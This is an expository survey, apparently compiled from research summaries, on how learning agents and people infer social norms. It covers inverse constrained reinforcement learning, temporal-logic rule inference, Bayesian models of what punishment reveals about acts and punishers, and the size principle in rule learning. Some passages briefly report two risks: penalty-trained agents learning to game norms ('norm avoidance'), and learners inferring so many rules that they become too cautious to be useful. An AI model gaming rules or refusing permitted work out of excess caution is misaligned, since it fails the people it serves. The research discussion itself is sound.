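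For example, suppose that 20 per cent of walks would pass through a courtyard if there were no rule, but none of ten walkers uses it. Each walk is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as probable with a ban on the courtyard as without one, so all ten together are 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, times as probable. An observer who gave the ban a 5 per cent probability beforehand should now give it 33 per cent.

The observer would have equally strong evidence of a ban if everyone had missed the courtyard by chance. If there is no rule, the probability that ten walkers all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. In a park with 20 such places and no rules, about two would remain unvisited. After 20 walks, the chance that everyone has missed a given place falls to about 1 per cent, and the factor in favour of a ban rises to 87.

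Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time. It calculates what share of trajectories would involve each place, action or other feature if people followed only the known reward. It discards any that appear in the demonstrations, bans the remaining candidate with the largest share, and recalculates. It stops when another ban would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. Without such a limit, the best fit would forbid everything that no demonstrator happened to do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another option, subtracting a penalty that grows with the number of constraints.

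In a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry found that more demonstrations and a stricter threshold reduced the number of spurious constraints. The algorithm missed a real ban on one diagonal move because demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban. They also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They derived the known reward from watching people walk to the same goal without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also inferred three spurious constraints. The method cannot distinguish an obstacle from a norm.

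### Learning constraints in larger worlds

Checking every place and action separately is impractical for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a neural network to classify actions as permitted or forbidden. Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the network's current constraints. The algorithm then compares the agent's trajectories with an expert's and adjusts the network to forbid more of what only the agent does. In their example, two bridges lead to a goal, and there is a lion on the shorter route. If an expert takes the longer route, a learner can infer that it should avoid the other bridge, even without knowing about the lion.

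A norm usually applies to people with different goals and abilities, so it matters whether a constraint learned from one agent also works for another. Anwar and colleagues used demonstrations by a simulated four-legged robot to teach their network a ban on moving too far backwards. They then applied the learned constraint to the same robot with two legs disabled, and to a robot with a different body and task. Both robots reached expert-level performance. Under constraints learned by two comparison methods, the robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints, which suggests those constraints forbade too much.

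Differences in what people want can also help an observer tell rules from tastes. If people with opposite tastes all avoid the same place, taste is a less likely explanation. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated travellers who preferred either grass or rocks and could not enter water. Their method sorts the journeys by apparent preference while searching for constraints that all the travellers share. On a grid of 25 squares, its mean squared error in identifying constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods.

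Sorting travellers by preference seems to explain little of this improvement. In a separate comparison over 50 trials, the error was 0.023 when the method allowed for two types of traveller and 0.027 when it treated them all as one type. The method also marked as banned some dry squares that no traveller had visited.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that looks for higher-reward alternatives close to what an expert did. The method learns from the demonstrations how the world responds to actions, then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results. If a changed version would have earned more reward, the method treats it as probably forbidden, since a perfect expert would have chosen it if it were allowed.

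In four simulated mazes, the areas that this method marked as forbidden overlapped with the real ones by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The main comparison method scored 0.425, although it also had data from agents that might have broken the constraints. On five simulated robot tasks, constraints from this method led to 34.6 to 96.8 per cent fewer violations than those from the comparison method.

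The assumption that the expert is perfect is hard to meet for human norms. Someone who takes a longer route out of habit, or does not know the shortcut, would appear to be obeying a rule. A learner that assumes too many rules may also become too cautious to be useful. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) address this trade-off between caution and usefulness with SafeQIL, an algorithm that scores actions on both their expected reward and the apparent safety of the situations involved.

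### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

A norm such as "return what you borrow" depends on what happened earlier, so a ban on a place or action cannot express it. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) proposed inferring norms written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "next", "eventually" and "until".

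Their method scores each candidate rule on its length and its violation cost. Shorter rules score better. The violation cost is the smallest number of time steps one must delete from a trajectory for the rest to satisfy the rule, with later steps counting for less. A good rule has a much lower violation cost for the demonstrator than for an agent that acts at random. A rule that nobody could break earns no credit, since the random agent would satisfy it too. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the better candidates, searches for rules that do well on both criteria.

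Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the method in two small worlds. In one, an agent was trying to stay in a good state, but each attempt succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. The correct rule was among the best candidates in all 20 runs when the method used the actions the agent chose, but in just two when it used only what happened. Using the chosen actions matters for norms that people try and fail to follow, such as the debt that the farmer in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation often could not deliver.

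The other world had a robot that was supposed to vacuum until the room was clean. In every run, the search instead found the rule "the room is always clean", which is shorter and leads to the same behaviour. The search took about nine hours with the version that considers actions, although this world had only 77 states.

Kasenberg and Scheutz prefer explicit rules partly because a standard reward function can fail on norms that require memory. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) demonstrated this with a simulated care robot. The patient occasionally gave or withdrew consent, and the robot had to act on the most recent signal. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and here the state did not include earlier signals. In each of 500 trials, a robot following the inferred reward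 did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of time steps.

Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that adding the patient's last signal to the state would solve the problem, but they reply that designers would have to know the norm already to know which parts of the past to include. This objection is reasonable for a robot that must learn many unfamiliar norms. However, the researchers also expected their own method to take a long time to find the consent norm, so the example is better evidence of a weakness in reward functions than of their alternative being practical.

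Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, give accountability as their other reason for explicit rules. They argue that an agent that has learned only from behaviour may know what to do but not why. An agent with explicit rules can use them to justify its actions, and people can correct the rules in conversation. Explicit rules also make it easier to see that different acts can satisfy the same norm. For example, calling a nurse and holding a patient's hand are both ways of attending to someone in pain.

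A learner that looks for rules can find them where there are none. Kasenberg and colleagues applied their method to agents that followed random rewards, and no norms, on a grid of 16 squares. The method still inferred rules, and an agent that followed them often earned almost as much as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues regard this as a strength because the rules captured the behaviour well. However, a newcomer to a group who inferred such rules would have learned spurious norms. This may do little harm while the newcomer only imitates others, but it could lead the newcomer to punish people for breaking rules that the group does not hold.

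### When people comply out of fear

An inferred reward can also fail to distinguish what people dislike doing from what they are afraid to do. Suppose an act gains someone 5 units of reward and the penalty for getting caught is 20. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the chance of getting caught is above 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, the expected penalty is 6, so the act is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and people comply. At 20 per cent, the expected penalty is 4, so the act is worth 1 and people break the rule.

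Suppose a learner watches while the chance of monitoring is 30 per cent and never sees anyone do the act. If it does not take monitoring into account, it may infer that people have a fixed dislike of the act. It will then wrongly predict that they will keep complying when the chance falls to 20 per cent. A learner that stored an absolute ban would make the same mistake. A learner that watched at 20 per cent might make the opposite error, concluding that people do not mind the act and failing to predict that they would stop at 30 per cent.

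Some people would comply without any threat because they think the act is wrong. Let *d* be how much they dislike doing it, and *p* the chance of getting caught. They comply when

5 − 20p − d < 0.

At p = 0.3, everyone with *d* above −1 complies, so compliance does not reveal whether someone disapproves strongly or not at all. At p = 0.2, only people with *d* above 1 comply. An observer therefore needs to see behaviour under different levels of monitoring. The group may have a real norm in both cases, but the learner mispredicts what will happen when enforcement changes.

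Arnold and colleagues describe a similar choice in a simulated shop. A shopper can buy a trinket worth 60 dollars for 30, or steal it and face a penalty of 100 if caught. If p is the chance of getting caught, buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 − 100p, ignoring a small deduction for time spent in the shop. Buying is therefore better only when p is above 30 per cent. They use the example to show that a learner that observes shoplifters will learn to shoplift. The same shopper would pay under close surveillance, and a learner might mistake this for honesty.

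### Adding sanctions to trajectories

Some of these problems become easier if the learner knows which steps of a trajectory other people punished. *NormGym* attaches such a label, ω, to every step that every agent takes. The label is 1 if the community sanctions the step and 0 otherwise. The newcomer's own reward is

R = R_task − λω,

where R_task is the reward from its task and λ is the cost of a sanction. What the newcomer wants and what the community punishes remain separate, so a change in enforcement need not look like a change in taste. In the earlier example, a learner that knew the gain and the penalty could use labels to estimate the chance of getting caught, and would predict violations once it fell below 25 per cent. It would need to see some violations first. *NormGym* does not test this ability, since it sanctions every violation.

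Labels also let a learner use violations as evidence, as Cranefield and colleagues' Bayesian method does. By contrast, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm discards a constraint as soon as one demonstrator violates it. In the courtyard example, suppose instead that people ignore a ban on 10 per cent of their walks, and that others punish 30 per cent of violations and 1 per cent of innocent walks. Ten people avoid the courtyard, which multiplies the odds of a ban by 7.6. If an eleventh person then walks through it and the learner has no label, the combined factor drops to 0.76, so the ban is slightly less likely than it was at the start. The combined factor is 23 if the learner sees someone punish the eleventh walker, and 0.54 if it sees that nobody does.

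Arnold and colleagues suggest grammatical inference for norms that depend on the past. This technique uses sequences labelled acceptable or unacceptable to infer a simple machine that distinguishes the two. Punished trajectories could serve as the unacceptable examples.

However, penalties do not guarantee that an agent learns the intended norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* warns that an agent trained with penalties may learn to game the norms, a problem it calls norm avoidance. A label also does not show why the punisher acted.

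## What people conclude about an act and its punisher

People who learn of a punishment judge the punisher as well as the act, and each judgement affects the other. In the early 2000s, Depoorter and Vanneste studied young adults who learned about penalties for sharing music files. Harsher penalties strengthened disapproval of file sharing among those who had never shared files and weakened it among those who had. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023) describes this result and cites another study, in which severe punishment of cheating did not increase disapproval among students with little trust in the institution. The artificial learners described so far would not show this pattern, because they treat a sanction either as evidence of a rule or as noise.

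### Punishment as a message

In *NormGym*'s reward formula, a sanction reduces the newcomer's reward, so the newcomer tries to avoid it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked whether people who reward and punish assume that a learner responds to sanctions this way or reads them as messages about what is correct.

Suppose a dog's owner gives it a biscuit for every step along the path towards the house. The dog learns the route if it takes each biscuit to mean "right move", but if it only wants biscuits, it does better by walking up and down the path all day and never going in. Ho and colleagues call this loop a positive reward cycle. A teacher who thought of rewards as incentives would avoid creating one.

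In one experiment, 39 people trained cartoon dogs to reach a house without entering the garden. They watched 24 moves and responded to each on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to treats. Thirty-six of them created at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of moves that returns the dog to where it started with a net reward. A group of 16 tended to reward any step onto the path and punish any step into the garden, whichever way the dog was heading. They seem to have been marking what was allowed rather than teaching the route, so their feedback resembles norm enforcement.

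*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect harmless punishments to be as effective as harmful ones, as long as they communicate something. People also expected punishment to teach more when its message was easier to infer. These results don't show how well punishment actually works.

People seem to consider an act more harmful when it is punished than when the same act goes unpunished. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment that found this among 270 adults, who imagined an alien universe where creatures "blick" and "gomp", without learning what the words meant. *Crime Because Punishment* reached a similar conclusion from four experiments with 890 participants.

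Someone who receives a message can also doubt it or change their opinion of the sender. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* found both effects for ordinary claims. People believed a claim more when it came from a reliable source and less when it came from an unreliable one. They also rated a source as more reliable when it said what they expected to hear.

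### A model of the observer

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in a longer paper that is also called *What people learn from punishment*, modelled how people form both judgements at once. The model uses inverse planning, which means inferring someone's beliefs and motives by asking which of them would have led to the observed choice. The observer imagines an authority choosing between doing nothing, punishing mildly and punishing harshly. For each response *p*, the authority adds up three considerations:

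U(p) = α_target U_target(p) + α₀ α_justice U_justice(p) + α₁ α_self U_self(p).

Each U on the right is the value of one consequence of the response, and α_target, α_justice and α_self are the weights this authority gives to the three consequences. The constants α₀ and α₁ are the same for every authority.

| Consequence | Value (U) | Weight (α) | What the weight measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the target | Zero for doing nothing, and more negative for harsher punishments | −0.5 to 0.5 | Bias: negative if the authority wants to hurt the target, positive if it wants to protect them |
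| Proportion to the wrong | Highest when the punishment fits the wrongness of the act, and lower when it is too lenient or too harsh | 0 to 1 | Concern for justice |
| Effects on the authority | Negative if punishing is costly, and positive if it is profitable | 0 to 1 | Selfishness |

To measure how proportionate a response is, the model scores its harshness, with zero for a fitting punishment, a negative score for one that is too lenient and a positive score for one that is too harsh. U_justice equals this score when it is negative, and −γ times the score when it is positive, where γ sets how much excessive harshness matters compared with leniency. Because U_justice depends on how wrong the act was, the authority's choice can be evidence of that wrongness, but it is weak evidence if the authority gives justice a low weight.

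The observer assumes that the authority usually, but not always, picks the response with the highest total. The probability of a response is proportional to exp(βU(p)), the same form as in the maximum-entropy model of people walking across a park. Bayes's rule then gives

P(wrongness, α | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, α) × P(wrongness, α),

where α stands for all three weights. From one choice, the observer therefore updates four beliefs: how wrong the act was, and how biased, just and selfish the authority is. Radkani and colleagues do not assume that authorities really decide in this way, only that observers imagine they do.

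### Experiments in invented societies

Radkani and colleagues invented societies with unfamiliar acts and punishments to control what participants believed beforehand. In one story, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the act was in that society, and how just, biased and selfish the authority was. They gave these ratings before learning how the authority responded, and again for each of the three possible responses.

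In Study 1, 358 participants each read six stories. In one story the authority cared about justice, and in another it did not particularly care. Three others described the act as wrong, somewhat wrong or not wrong, and the sixth gave no information about the authority's concern for justice or the wrongness of the act. The authority had nothing to gain or lose by punishing.

Overall, participants rated an act 0.65 points more wrong if the authority punished it than if it did nothing. When they knew nothing about the act but believed the authority was just, the difference was 1.28 points, and a harsh punishment had a larger effect than a mild one. When they believed the authority cared little about justice, the difference was still about 0.7 points, roughly half as large, although Radkani and colleagues describe punishment by an unjust authority as failing to communicate wrongness. If the story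 had already said the act was harmless, the difference was only about 0.3 points.

Participants who were sure about the act learned more about the authority instead. If they thought the act was wrong, they rated an authority that punished it 2.2 points higher on concern for justice than one that did nothing. For a somewhat wrong act, the difference was about 1 point. For a harmless act, they rated the authority that punished about 1.5 points lower than the one that did nothing.

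Leniency can also damage an authority's reputation. Participants thought an authority that ignored a wrong act was biased in the offender's favour. In an earlier version of the study, which had 100 participants, Radkani and Saxe found that beliefs about an authority's concern for justice changed most when it failed to punish a very harmful act.

Study 2, with 535 participants, varied whether the authority and the target were allies, competitors or neither. Participants learned more about the act when the response was surprising, as when an ally punished it or a competitor did not. The model predicts this because bias cannot explain why someone would punish an ally. The effect was clear when participants had no other information, but only marginally significant when they already believed that the authority was just.

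Study 3, with 361 participants, varied whether punishing benefited the authority, hurt it or did neither. Participants judged the authority as less selfish and more just the more its choice went against its interests. These consequences for the authority did not change what participants thought of the act, perhaps because they had already read in every story whether the act was wrong.

In study 1, Radkani and colleagues fitted the model's constants to five of the six stories and predicted the changes in belief for the remaining one, repeating this for each story. They then kept the constants fixed and predicted the results of studies 2 and 3. For comparison, they fitted two simpler models that predicted each belief separately. One used only the harm to the target, and the other also used the effect of punishing on the authority. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual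 changes in belief, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Belief about | Inverse planning, study 1 | Inverse planning, studies 2 and 3 | Harm only, studies 2 and 3 | Harm and effects on the authority, studies 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Concern for justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

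The low figure for selfishness in study 1 is unsurprising because the authority had nothing to gain or lose, so participants had little reason to change their minds. Both simpler models predict beliefs about the authority's concern for justice much worse than the inverse planning model because they assume harsher punishment always moves this belief in the same direction. The direction actually depends on how wrong the observer thinks the act was.

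These correlations compare averages over many participants, so they don't show that any individual reasons as the model assumes. The model also failed to predict that participants would see unjust authorities as more selfish in general. Radkani and colleagues suggest that people's ideas of selfishness and justice may be more closely connected than the model allows.

### Why one punishment can divide its audience

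The model can also explain why two reasonable people draw opposite lessons from the same punishment. Suppose that when the engineer takes a phone call, the manager can do nothing, warn the engineer or suspend them. For simplicity, assume that taking the call is either harmless or seriously wrong, and that the manager is either fair or unfair. A fair manager cares only about making the punishment proportionate to the act, and an unfair one cares only about hurting the engineer.

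Let the harm from the three responses be 0, 0.5 and 1, and let β be 4. An unfair manager with a bias of −0.5 values the responses at 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Multiplying these values by β and taking exponentials gives 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so this manager chooses a suspension with probability 7.4/11.1, or 67 per cent. For a fair manager, a response loses value in proportion to the gap between the punishment and the wrong, and the same calculation gives the probabilities in the first two rows below.

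| Manager and act | Nothing | Warning | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair manager, harmless call | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Fair manager, seriously wrong call | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| Unfair manager, either kind of call | 9% | 24% | 67% |

The manager suspends the engineer, and two people hear about it. The new employee has heard that the manager is fair, but doesn't know whether the group minds phone calls in meetings. A contractor has taken such calls for years and sees no harm in them, but has never met the manager. Bayes's rule changes their beliefs as follows.

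| Observer | Call is wrong, before | Call is wrong, after | Manager is fair, before | Manager is fair, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New employee | 50% | 91% | 90% | 86% |
| Contractor | 10% | 20% | 50% | 13% |

The new employee now condemns the call, and the contractor condemns the manager. The gap between them on each question has grown from 40 percentage points to more than 70.

Both observers reason correctly. They agree about how fair and unfair managers behave, and they apply the same rule to the same fact. The suspension is strong evidence against the manager being fair and the call being harmless at once, so each observer has to give up one of those beliefs and gives up the one they were less sure of.

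Two people who trust the manager equally can come to trust the manager more or less after the same punishment, depending on what they already think of the act. Suppose a third colleague shares the contractor's 50 per cent trust in the manager, but is 90 per cent sure that taking calls is wrong. After the suspension, this colleague's trust rises to 54 per cent, while the contractor's falls to 13 per cent. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows more generally that people with opposing beliefs can both become more confident after seeing the same evidence, while following Bayes's rule.

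More punishments of the same kind may not lead people to agree. In a fourth study, Radkani and colleagues asked participants to read about an authority that harshly punished daxing on four consecutive days. One group of 57 had learned beforehand that daxing was wrong. Another group of 52 knew nothing about daxing but believed that the authority was just. By the fourth day, both groups thought that daxing was wrong and that the authority was just.

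Another 56 participants had learned that daxing was harmless. After four punishments, they still differed by 2 points from the group that had learned it was wrong. Both groups had started out uncertain whether the authority was just, but they now differed by about 1.7 points on that question too. The punishments did not convince anyone that daxing was morally right.

In the phone call example, the contractor would have to see eight identical suspensions before thinking the call more likely to be wrong than harmless. A suspension of one of the manager's friends would be much better evidence, because a grudge could not explain it.

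This reasoning can explain only a limited amount of polarisation. Someone who follows Bayes's rule cannot expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction on average. Before hearing about the suspension, the contractor would have given the three responses probabilities of 44, 18 and 38 per cent. Those responses would have changed the contractor's trust in the manager to 90, 32 and 13 per cent respectively, and the average of these figures, weighted by the probabilities of the responses, is the original 50 per cent.

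In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that people's opinions often drift in predictable directions as they sort themselves into ideological camps. If so, models like that of Radkani and colleagues leave part of polarisation unexplained. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst rejects the standard Bayesian assumptions under which predictable polarisation must be irrational, rather than concluding that people are irrational.

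### What punishers can lose

Radkani and colleagues treat an authority as legitimate when people see it as unselfish, impartial and benevolent. If one punishment makes an authority seem less legitimate, people may also become less willing to obey its other rules. In *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, Alam and Rai (2025) asked 528 people to read about John, whom the police fined 1,000 dollars and sentenced to community service for a noisy protest in a park.

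Participants who read that John was protesting against government corruption rated the legitimacy of the police at 3.15 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that he was defending people's freedom to treat animals however they liked rated it at 4.50. The first group was also less willing to obey the police in general, averaging 4.78 compared with 5.49.

The police's reputation affected participants' judgements less than John's cause did. In another experiment, with 608 participants, Alam and Rai described the police as either widely respected for fairness or often criticised for corruption. This changed ratings of legitimacy by 0.6 points, while John's cause changed them by 1.1. Only the cause affected participants' willingness to obey. A smaller experiment with 272 people who had criminal records showed the same pattern.

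These results partly fit the inverse planning model, which predicts that someone who considers a protest harmless will think less of whoever punishes it. But the model also predicts that an authority's reputation will matter more when people have weaker views about the act. Alam and Rai therefore ran a version in which John handed out fliers either against littering or in favour of the freedom to litter. Participants who agreed with the fliers still gave the police lower ratings, 3.36 compared with 4.50.

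Alam and Rai see this as a sign that moral agreement can outweigh reputation even when people's moral views are weak. The experiment may not settle the question, because someone can feel mildly about litter and still be confident that handing out fliers does not deserve a $500 fine.

All these studies asked people what they thought of imaginary events, and people may not act on what they say. Twardawski, Mischkowski and Hechler (2026), in *Severity over source*, used real money. Participants could steal points from another person, and either the victim or an observer could then pay to take points from the thief. The 174 people who stole and were punished saw harsher punishments as more hostile and more self-serving. Whether the victim or an observer had punished them made little difference. Those who saw more hostility were less willing to reconcile with the punisher and tended to be less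 generous when they later divided money with a stranger.

According to the inverse planning model, a harsh punishment should look less hostile when the theft was larger, because the punishment is closer to proportionate. Twardawski and colleagues found a slight difference in this direction, but it was not statistically significant. Their participants were the people being punished, who may judge punishment differently from bystanders. Because the punishers chose how severe to be, the experiment also cannot establish that severity itself caused the hostile interpretations.

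Radkani and colleagues' experiments also tested only English-speaking adults in the United States, and each story had a single authority with the power to punish. In ordinary groups, norms often depend on many members of roughly equal standing. An observer who sees three colleagues object to a phone call has less reason to suspect a personal grudge than if only one had objected, unless the colleagues are copying one another. Participants could also take the stories as true, whereas a real observer may have to allow for false reports.

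A punisher may also anticipate what the audience will conclude. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) models authorities that do this. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* extends the approach to an authority that wants to teach a norm to a polarised audience and keep its legitimacy with them. These aims can conflict, as when the suspension taught the new employee a rule but made the contractor lose trust in the manager.

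Participants in Radkani and colleagues' experiments always knew which act the authority was punishing, because the story named it. A newcomer to a real meeting would often have to infer the act too.

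## How broad a rule people infer from a few violations

An observer who knows which act someone punished must still decide how far the rule extends. When the colleague rebuked the junior engineer for answering a phone, the rule could have covered phone calls, all phone use, or only phone calls by junior staff. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir point out in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023) that people hardly ever spell out the full scope of a rule outside the law, and that when parents state moral rules to young children, they mostly say "no" or "don't".

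### Why examples favour the smaller rule

Observers can choose between such rules using the size principle. If several rules cover all the violations an observer knows of, those violations give most support to the rule that forbids the least. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir explain the idea with dice in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (2020). Someone rolls a die out of sight and reads out 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1. Both a four-sided and a ten-sided die could produce these numbers, but it would be a strange coincidence if a ten-sided die never rolled above four. Each roll is 2.5 times as probable with the four-sided die, so the eight rolls together are about 1,500 times as probable.

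The same calculation works for rules. If a rule *r* forbids a certain number of kinds of act, size(r), and the observer learns of *n* violations, then

P(D | r) = (1 / size(r))ⁿ.

Suppose three violations all fall among four kinds of act. One candidate rule forbids only those four kinds, and another forbids twenty. The violations are (20/4)³ = 125 times as probable under the narrow rule, up from 5 times after one violation and 25 times after two. Even an observer who initially thought the broad rule ten times as likely should now favour the narrow one by 12.5 to 1.

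This formula assumes that the known violations are drawn at random, and independently of each other, from everything the rule forbids, which is often untrue. If people rarely commit the other sixteen offences, so that the first four make up 90 per cent of all violations, the factor drops from 125 to (1/0.9)³, or about 1.4. If three people describe the same incident, or a teacher picks three similar examples, the observer's evidence is closer to one example than three.

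The principle also does not apply to someone who watches acts as they happen, like the new employee in the meeting. The engineer's phone would have rung whichever rule was in force, so the rebuke gave the employee no reason to prefer the narrower rule.

### Acting and allowing

Many rules forbid people to do something but do not require them to stop others from doing it. For example, a rule against breaking promises usually covers only one's own promises. People who see only examples of someone causing an outcome infer a rule that forbids causing it but not allowing it. The size principle can explain this inference, because cases of causing the outcome are a subset of cases of causing or allowing it.

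Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, showed people examples of violations and asked which further cases broke the same rule. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, people counted a failure to prevent an outcome as a violation only if the examples had included such failures, and not if they had seen only acts that caused the outcome.

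People inferred the narrower rule from a single example, which the size principle can't easily explain. If half the violations of the wider rule were failures to prevent something, one example of an act would only double the odds of the narrower rule. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people also have an overhypothesis, a general belief about what rules are like, which they form from rules they already know. This belief sets their Bayesian prior. Most rules they have met forbid acts, so they expect the next one to do the same.

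Ayars and Nichols tested whether experience could change this expectation. In their first experiment, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules that also forbade allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In the second experiment, three such rules had a stronger effect than one. In the third, participants who had read about laws that hold people liable for accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. The bias therefore responds to evidence, so it is plausible that people acquired it from evidence, but an innate bias could also be adjustable.

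May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, notes that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning must explain broad rules as well as narrow ones. The size principle allows children to infer broad rules if they see people blamed for omissions. May also thinks Nichols gives too much weight to what parents say. Parents tell children not to lie but don't list the exceptions, and children learn over time that nobody gets punished for white lies.

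*Learning social rules* raises a different objection, that people should ask what a moral rule is for and widen it if it serves that purpose badly, as legislators do when they close a loophole. This may be a good way to improve a rule, but it is risky when learning one, because a newcomer who widened a group's rule to suit its purpose could end up with a spurious norm.

### One group or everyone

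A rule can also be narrow because it binds only some people. Partington and colleagues call such rules parochial, and rules that bind everyone inclusive. In their 2023 experiments, 480 adults learned about an island of about 100 creatures in two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. Roughly 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video that picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each one "This is against the rule." They then judged whether other ribbon-wearers were breaking the rule, including a visitor from neither group. Participants repeated the task with hats.

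The experiment varied how much of the population belonged to the violators' group. If the rule bound everyone, the probability that all four violators would come from a 20 per cent minority would be only 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625, whereas it would be unremarkable for all four to come from an 80 per cent majority. The first row of the table shows how probable an inclusive rule should seem to a learner who follows the size principle and starts out considering both kinds of rule equally likely. The other rows show how often participants applied the rule to each ribbon-wearer.

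| | Violators' group is 20% of islanders | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an inclusive rule for an unbiased learner | Under 1% | 6% | 29% |
| Applied to the other group | 28% | 39% | 48% |
| Applied to the visitor | 42% | 48% | 53% |
| Applied to another member of the violators' group | 90% | 87% | 92% |

Participants were more willing to extend the rule when the violators came from a larger group, as the size principle predicts. They also extended it far more often than an unbiased learner would. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may expect norms to apply broadly unless they learn otherwise.

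A shared prior of this kind cannot explain the figures by itself. If the share of inclusive answers is treated as a degree of belief, as Partington and colleagues do, participants would have needed prior odds in favour of an inclusive rule of about 240 to 1 in the 20 per cent condition, 10 to 1 in the 50 per cent condition and 2 to 1 in the 80 per cent condition. The figures make more sense if people counted the four violations as one example. The prior odds would then be between about 1.2 and 1.9 to 1 in all three conditions. This way of counting would be reasonable for someone who suspected that the video's maker had chosen four similar cases. Participants may also have had different priors from one another.

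An older explanation of parochial rules is that people automatically assume a group's habits are binding on its members. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, children heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, and most then said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat a red berry. In the island experiment, equal shares of both groups wore ribbons, so this assumption cannot explain why the size of the group mattered. It may still affect learning elsewhere. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021), in *Is children's norm learning rational?*, argue that earlier studies were wrong to measure bias by comparing children's answers with chance, because a child who infers a parochial rule is not biased if the evidence favours one.

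Partington and colleagues repeated the 20 and 80 per cent conditions with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds resembled the adults. Among their usable answers, 33 per cent limited the rule to the violators' group when that group was a minority, and 18 per cent did so when it was a majority. For five- and six-year-olds the figures were 8 and 15 per cent, so these children mostly applied the rule to outsiders in both conditions. When they stated the rule in their own words, however, their answers varied somewhat with group size.

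Nobody on the island punished anyone, so participants had only the label, which they had no reason to doubt. A real punishment could reflect prejudice. If a punisher watches only the minority, every punishment will fall on the minority whether the rule is parochial or inclusive. Four punishments would then not favour the parochial rule at all, instead of favouring it by a factor of 625.

### Acts that no example covers

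People also draw conclusions about acts that nobody has mentioned. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told 80 adults about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules. Half read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and half read that mice must not visit them. All then rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average was 1.93 after the two permissions and 5.74 after the two prohibitions. Both groups assumed that the opposite of the stated rules applied to everything else.

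Another 40 adults read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. They tended to think the green barn was not forbidden, but their average permissibility rating for it was only 4.02, not significantly above the midpoint of the scale. In a version for children aged four to six, older children were more likely than younger ones to conclude from two prohibitions that the green barn was allowed.

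An observer of punishments learns mainly what is prohibited, and so may assume that everything else is permitted. That assumption makes sense if the rules come from someone trying to be informative, such as the author of a rule book. But people who punish are reacting to what others happen to do, so if nobody has yet tried an act, the lack of punishment is little evidence that it is permitted.

### What young children infer without punishments

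Very young children can infer norms from much less. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) had an adult teach two- and three-year-olds a simple game, which a puppet then played incorrectly. Children of both ages objected to or corrected the puppet more often than when it did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) gives an example of what three-year-olds say to puppets in such studies: "No, it does not go like this!"

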